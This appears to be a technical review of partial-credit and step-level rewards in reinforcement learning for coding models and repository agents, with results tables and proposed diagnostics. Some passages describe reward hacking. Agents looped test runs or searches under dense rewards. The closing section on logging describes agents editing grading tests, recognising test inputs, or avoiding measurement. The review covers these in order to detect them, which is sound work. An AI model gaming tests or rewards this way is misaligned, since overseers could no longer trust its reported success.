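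| Model | Algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass-rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The pass-rate reward raised the single-attempt score by at most 0.3 points. It lowered the 16-attempt score by 1.7 to 2.3 points in every comparison, so models trained with it solved slightly fewer problems in at least one of 16 attempts. Models learned much the same skills from the two rewards. For the first model trained with GRPO, the two trained versions either both solved or both failed 97% of the training problems.

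The pass-rate reward sped up early learning under GRPO, but its lead over the binary reward faded as training went on. Under RLOO the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small differences in partial credit when few attempts succeed. They also tried to keep the early lead by using the pass rate for the first 256 of 768 updates and the binary reward after that. This model finished at 40.6 and 57.8, almost the same as the model trained on the binary reward alone. Giving harder tests more weight did no better, at 40.4 and 55.3.

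Their explanation concerns problems on which every attempt in a group fails, where partial credit should help most because the binary reward gives no update. Li and colleagues took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and 392 problems of this kind for which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could write a correct solution. For each problem, they made one small update from the 16 failed attempts, which barely changed the model's probability of writing DeepSeek-R1's solution. The same kind of update clearly raised that probability when they added a reworded correct solution to the group.

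They then repeated the measurement with one failed attempt at a time. Within a group, some attempts raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it, so the effects largely cancelled. One problem asks for the product, for each cell in a grid, of all the other numbers in the grid. A program that multiplies everything together and then divides by each cell's number passes 84% of the tests before its huge integers make it time out. Another program takes an approach that could work but has a bug, and passes fewer tests. The pass-rate reward therefore reinforces the first program, whose approach is a dead end, and discourages the second, which needs a small fix.

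To estimate how common this is, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed attempt with the correct solution and label it a near miss or a dead end. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 groups. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one dead end got a positive advantage while at least one near miss got a negative one. The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it fell to between 21.5% and 26.6%, while the 36.5% figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%.

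A pass-fraction potential ranks states the same way, so it would reward an agent for the edit that introduces the big division. Setting the final potential to 0 would stop this reward from changing the best policy, but it wouldn't make the early updates more useful. Li and colleagues studied only short Python programs. A repository agent gets more chances to correct a bad approach, but it also makes more edits for which the potential can be misleading.

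Wang and colleagues got better results from partial credit by reweighting the tests. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems, giving it up to four attempts at each, with test feedback between attempts. On a set of Codeforces problems, GRPO scored 31.61 with a binary reward and 29.41 with the raw pass rate. Their method, VeRPO, which weights tests by difficulty and rarity and keeps a reward for complete success, scored 40.44.

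VeRPO still scored 34.68 without its test-weighting term, so about a third of the 8.83-point gain comes from something other than partial credit, perhaps the discount that VeRPO applies to successes that take more attempts. The gain over GRPO was also largest on Codeforces, and averaged 3.12 points across six benchmarks.

### Partial credit on repositories

Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on repository tasks, where most tests already pass. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model, on 4,455 tasks from R2E-Gym and varied only the reward and the credit rule between runs. They then tested each model eight times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and on the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

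| Training reward | Verified, one attempt | Verified, at least one of eight | Pro (Python), one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.00 | 50.60 | 12.17 |
| Binary | 34.63 | 56.80 | 16.54 |
| Harmonic mean of F2P and P2P pass rates | 34.45 | 58.00 | 16.92 |
| Harmonic mean, with snapshot credit | 35.55 | 58.40 | 19.36 |
| VeRPO, adapted to repositories | 34.45 | 55.40 | 19.50 |
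| CodeLift, final patch only | 35.83 | 57.80 | 19.88 |
| CodeLift | 38.30 | 62.80 | 20.16 |

The raw pass rate and the fixed difficulty weights don't appear in the table because Xu and colleagues stopped both runs at about step 50. They had decided before training to stop any model whose validation score stayed below the untrained model's for 30 steps. The harmonic mean corrects the most obvious fault of the pass fraction by balancing the two kinds of test. It avoided the collapse but did no better than the binary reward on Verified.

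CodeLift makes two changes to the binary reward. Scoring the final patch with weights that depend on which tests fail together added 1.20 points on Verified and 3.34 on Pro. Crediting parts of the rollout according to snapshots then added 2.47 on Verified and 0.28 on Pro. With the harmonic mean as the scoring rule instead, snapshot credit added 1.10 on Verified and 2.44 on Pro, reversing the pattern. Random variation between training runs is the simpler explanation for this reversal, but snapshot credit may interact with the scoring rule.

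Xu and colleagues report that CodeLift leads the binary reward on Verified by 3.67 points (95% interval 2.10 to 5.28) and its own final-patch version by 2.47 points (0.95 to 4.03). They calculated these intervals by resampling the benchmark tasks while keeping the trained models fixed. They trained each method only once in this setting, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

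Experiments with Counterfactual Rollout Replay, discussed below, give a rough idea of that variation. Li and colleagues (not the group that studied competitive programming) trained each method with three random seeds and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8 points on Verified for the main methods. If CodeLift's runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The 3.67-point lead is then very likely real, and the 2.47-point gain from snapshots probably is too. The 0.28-point difference on Pro could easily be chance.

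Scores can also vary between checkpoints of one run. After step 180, the binary model's monitored score on Verified ranged from 30.4% to 35.0%, while CodeLift's stayed between 35.8% and 36.2%. Xu and colleagues had decided in advance to evaluate step 200, so they couldn't pick a checkpoint that happened to score well.

They also trained a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, on 1,100 tasks from SWE-rebench. Compared with the binary reward, CodeLift raised the chance of solving a Verified task in four attempts by 2.20 points with RLOO and 4.44 points with GRPO. On the Pro tasks, the untrained model solved 34.59% in one attempt. Binary training left this almost unchanged, at 34.30% with RLOO and 34.77% with GRPO, while CodeLift raised it to 35.95% and 35.76%. These gains are small but positive under both algorithms.

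### Credit for each change in the tests

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 Python tasks with 16 rollouts per task. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and averaged the results over four attempts per task. The table includes versions of SWE-MILE with parts removed.

| Training method | Verified | Pro | Turns per Verified task |
|---|---|---|---|
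| Untrained model | 53.6 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| GRPO with the binary reward | 58.2 | 33.9 | 113.5 |
| SWE-MILE without navigation or test credit | 59.4 | 34.7 | 115.5 |
| SWE-MILE with navigation credit only | 60.7 | 35.8 | 96.4 |
| SWE-MILE with test credit only | 62.0 | 38.0 | 87.3 |
| SWE-MILE without credit for later changes | 61.4 | 38.3 | 94.4 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 39.3 | 81.8 |

The full method beats GRPO by 5.6 points on Verified and 5.4 on Pro, but it also includes a navigation potential, which rewards finding relevant files, and a different way of computing advantages. The version without either potential is a better control. Adding only the test potential to that version raises scores by 2.6 points on Verified and 3.3 on Pro, and removing it from the full method lowers them by 3.1 and 3.5. So the test potential seems to add about 3 points, roughly twice as much as the navigation potential.

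The outcome-only control also differs from SWE-MILE in how it rewards a rollout that hits its limit with a correct patch. SWE-MILE gives less reward the more turns the agent spent after the patch first became correct, while the control gives a flat 0.6. Some of the difference in turns may come from that rule. The result is still useful, since the agent trained with SWE-MILE solved more tasks than the GRPO agent in about 30% fewer turns.

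Cui and colleagues also varied the weights of the two potentials. Scores rose and then fell as either weight grew, and too large a test weight lowered scores more than too large a navigation weight. They suggest that strong step rewards suppress exploration. SWE-MILE deducts nothing at submission, so a large weight also moves the training goal away from the binary reward. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

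In a second experiment, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was trained to write whole repositories from a specification, with a step reward that depended only on tests. SWE-MILE scored 54.7 on Doc2Repo, versus 51.3 for GRPO, and 33.1 on NL2Repo-Bench, versus 28.0. Doc2Repo has only 50 tasks and NL2Repo-Bench only 104, and there is no version of this experiment without test credit.

Cui and colleagues compared SWE-MILE with four other ways to credit steps or process. The best of the four, SWE-TRACE, uses a language model to write a rubric for each task and score the rollout against it. It reached 60.5 on Verified and 36.6 on Pro. The gated step rewards of Sun and colleagues reached 57.9 and 34.1, no better than GRPO on Verified. Cui and colleagues reimplemented all four methods, so some of these scores may be lower than the methods' own developers could have achieved.

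The main weakness in this evidence is the choice of checkpoint. Cui and colleagues evaluated every fifth training step and reported the best result. The run whose costs they list had 9,600 rollouts, or 50 updates of 192 rollouts each, which gives about ten checkpoints. With 500 tasks and four attempts each, sampling alone gives a score a standard error of up to 1.1 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good, the highest score among them would be too high by up to about 1.7 points on average. This inflates the scores of all the methods, so the comparison isn't necessarily unfair, but the differences are noisier than they seem. They report no spread across repeated training runs.

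Other step rewards have made agents worse. Without a gate, the agent that Sun and colleagues trained ran search commands until its turns ran out. In a Stanford student project, dense rewards similarly led to repeated test runs and a pass rate of zero. Because the project is coursework, it is an example of what can go wrong but weak evidence of how often it does.

### Credit without a potential

Counterfactual Rollout Replay credits an action by comparing its outcome with that of an alternative. After a rollout, Li and colleagues pick up to four decisions where the model was uncertain, preferring edits to reads. For each, they restore the repository to its state before the decision, sample a different action and let the agent continue to the end. The original action's advantage is the binary reward of the original rollout minus that of the alternative, so it is +1 if only the original solved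 the task and 0 if both succeeded or both failed.

This estimate doesn't depend on how many tests pass along the way, so an edit that temporarily breaks eight tests isn't penalised for that, and the agent gets no credit for passing tests on a dead end. But comparing against only one alternative is noisy, because the agent's later choices also affect whether each rollout succeeds.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 3,472 tasks that had passed their rerun filter. On Verified, GRPO solved 36.4% of tasks, SWE-TRACE 39.1% and Counterfactual Rollout Replay 41.7%. Adding SWE-TRACE's rubric scores to Counterfactual Rollout Replay raised the result to 44.9%, so different sources of step credit may complement each other. The three single methods used different amounts of compute. GRPO took 188 GPU-hours and Counterfactual Rollout Replay took 321, including 133 for the alternative rollouts. When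 Li and colleagues let GRPO train for the same elapsed time, it reached 36.7%, which left Counterfactual Rollout Replay 5.0 points ahead.

Most of Counterfactual Rollout Replay's gain over ordinary GRPO came from using the alternative rollouts to assign credit, rather than from finding more successes to train on. Li and colleagues tested this with a version that used the same number of alternative rollouts but trained on the better of the two branches. With 48 GPU-hours each, ordinary GRPO scored 33.3%, this version 34.4% and Counterfactual Rollout Replay 36.2%.

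The method is sensitive to the overhead of restoring and replaying a repository. When Li and colleagues doubled that overhead in the 48-hour setting, the score fell to 34.8%. When they quadrupled it, the score was 33.2%, slightly below GRPO's. A test potential adds much less overhead because the model doesn't have to generate any more text.

Both methods gain about 5 points over GRPO, but the models, training tasks and evaluation rules differ too much to rank the methods. A direct comparison on one model would be valuable because Counterfactual Rollout Replay estimates an action's effect on the chance of success, which the pass fraction only approximates.

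### Comparisons that are still missing

None of the studies above sets the final potential to 0, so none tests the method in the form the invariance guarantee covers. SWE-MILE keeps the gain in potential when the agent submits. CodeLift and VeRPO reward the score reached, and Counterfactual Rollout Replay does not use a potential function.

The studies also don't measure how flaky tests affect a test potential. Li and colleagues corrupted replayed outputs, but they trained their agent on a binary reward. Xu and colleagues found that the starting repositories of some tasks gave different test results on different runs. Excluding those tasks changed the raw pass rate's ratio of regression penalty to progress reward only from 3.71 to 3.68. This shows that flaky tests don't cause the imbalance, but not how well an agent learns from noisy step rewards.

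The most important gap is that no study compares rewarding changes in a potential at each step with rewarding the same potential once at the end. The closest evidence comes from CodeLift's final-patch version, which suggests that credit for intermediate states can help. But CodeLift credits a stretch of work based on the score it reached relative to other rollouts, not on how much it changed the score.

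A trainer could settle both the timing question and the question of the final potential with four versions of one training run:

- The binary reward alone.
- The binary reward plus the final potential, paid once at the end.
- The binary reward plus the change in potential for each action, with the final potential kept.
- The same as the third version, with the final potential set to 0.

The second and third versions differ only in when the agent receives reward, and the third and fourth differ only in the final potential. The third and fourth need an algorithm that credits actions separately, because without one the fourth is identical to the first. A fifth version could add random failures to the P2P results in the probes but not in the final grading.

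Three seeds per version would usually be enough to detect a true difference as small as 2 points if the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points, because the difference between two three-run averages would then have a standard error of about 0.65. At the 188 GPU-hours that Li and colleagues spent on a GRPO run, the first four versions would take about 2,300 GPU-hours, plus the CPU time for the probes.

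### What to log during training

Benchmark scores taken every few steps show that a run is going wrong but rarely show why. The following six quantities can be computed from data that a trainer using a test potential already has.

| Quantity | How to compute it | What a bad value looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Regression penalty relative to progress reward | Average reward lost by patches that break more than they fix, divided by the average gained by patches that fix more than they break | Far above 1. The raw pass rate gave 3.71 and CodeLift 1.08 |
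| Positive advantage going to unchanged patches | Sum of positive advantages for patches that leave the pass fraction where it started, divided by the sum for all patches | More than half. It was 58.3% in the raw pass-rate run that collapsed |
| Rollout groups with any signal | Share of groups in which at least one advantage isn't 0, before any filtering | No higher than under the binary reward, which means the potential adds nothing |
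| Break-and-repair cycles | Sum of step rewards between two moments with identical test results, and the number of such cycles per rollout | A positive sum, or a count that keeps rising |
| Edits to test files | Attempts to change grading tests or test configuration, per 1,000 rollouts | A rate above the untrained model's, or one that rises during training |
| Gap between potential and success | Average rise in potential over a rollout, plotted next to the share of rollouts with a binary reward of 1 | The potential rises while success stays flat or falls |

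A high share of groups with signal isn't a good sign by itself. CodeLift and VeRPO both gave a signal to many more groups than the binary reward did, and VeRPO cut the share without one from 60–70% to less than 25%. But the raw pass rate also gives dense signals, and it failed in both settings. The trainer should therefore count the groups that contain a success separately from the groups whose only signal is partial credit. If the second kind dominates, the run depends on the kind of update that barely moved the model towards a correct solution in the competitive-programming experiment.

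The shaping rewards over a break-and-repair cycle should sum to exactly 0 when γ = 1 and the test weights are fixed. Any other value points to a fault in the implementation, such as clipping, a changed set of weights or a flaky result measured twice. A trainer can check this on recorded rollouts before training starts. The number of cycles is harder to interpret, since refactoring normally breaks some tests for a few turns. A rising count is suspicious if the number of solved tasks doesn't rise too.

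The trainer should also log how often the agent reruns tests without editing anything in between, to detect whether it has learned to run tests repeatedly. A drop in test runs is a warning sign too if the credit rule depends on snapshots, because the agent may be avoiding measurement.

Test-file edits are easy to count, but a low count doesn't rule out cheating. An agent penalised for editing tests may switch to writing code that recognises the test inputs. That would widen the gap between its success on the training tests and its success on a second set of tests not used in the reward. A trainer who can run only one extra check should keep such a set for a few hundred tasks.

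The broadest warning sign is a gap between potential and success. In the ungated run of Sun and colleagues, total reward alone would have made training look healthy. A plot comparing potential with success should show the rise in potential rather than its final value, because a task with 4 F2P and 200 P2P tests starts at a pass fraction of 0.98. If the last probe of a rollout finds every test passing but the binary reward is 0, either a test is flaky or the probe and the final grader run under different conditions. The trainer should fix that before drawing conclusions from the other numbers.
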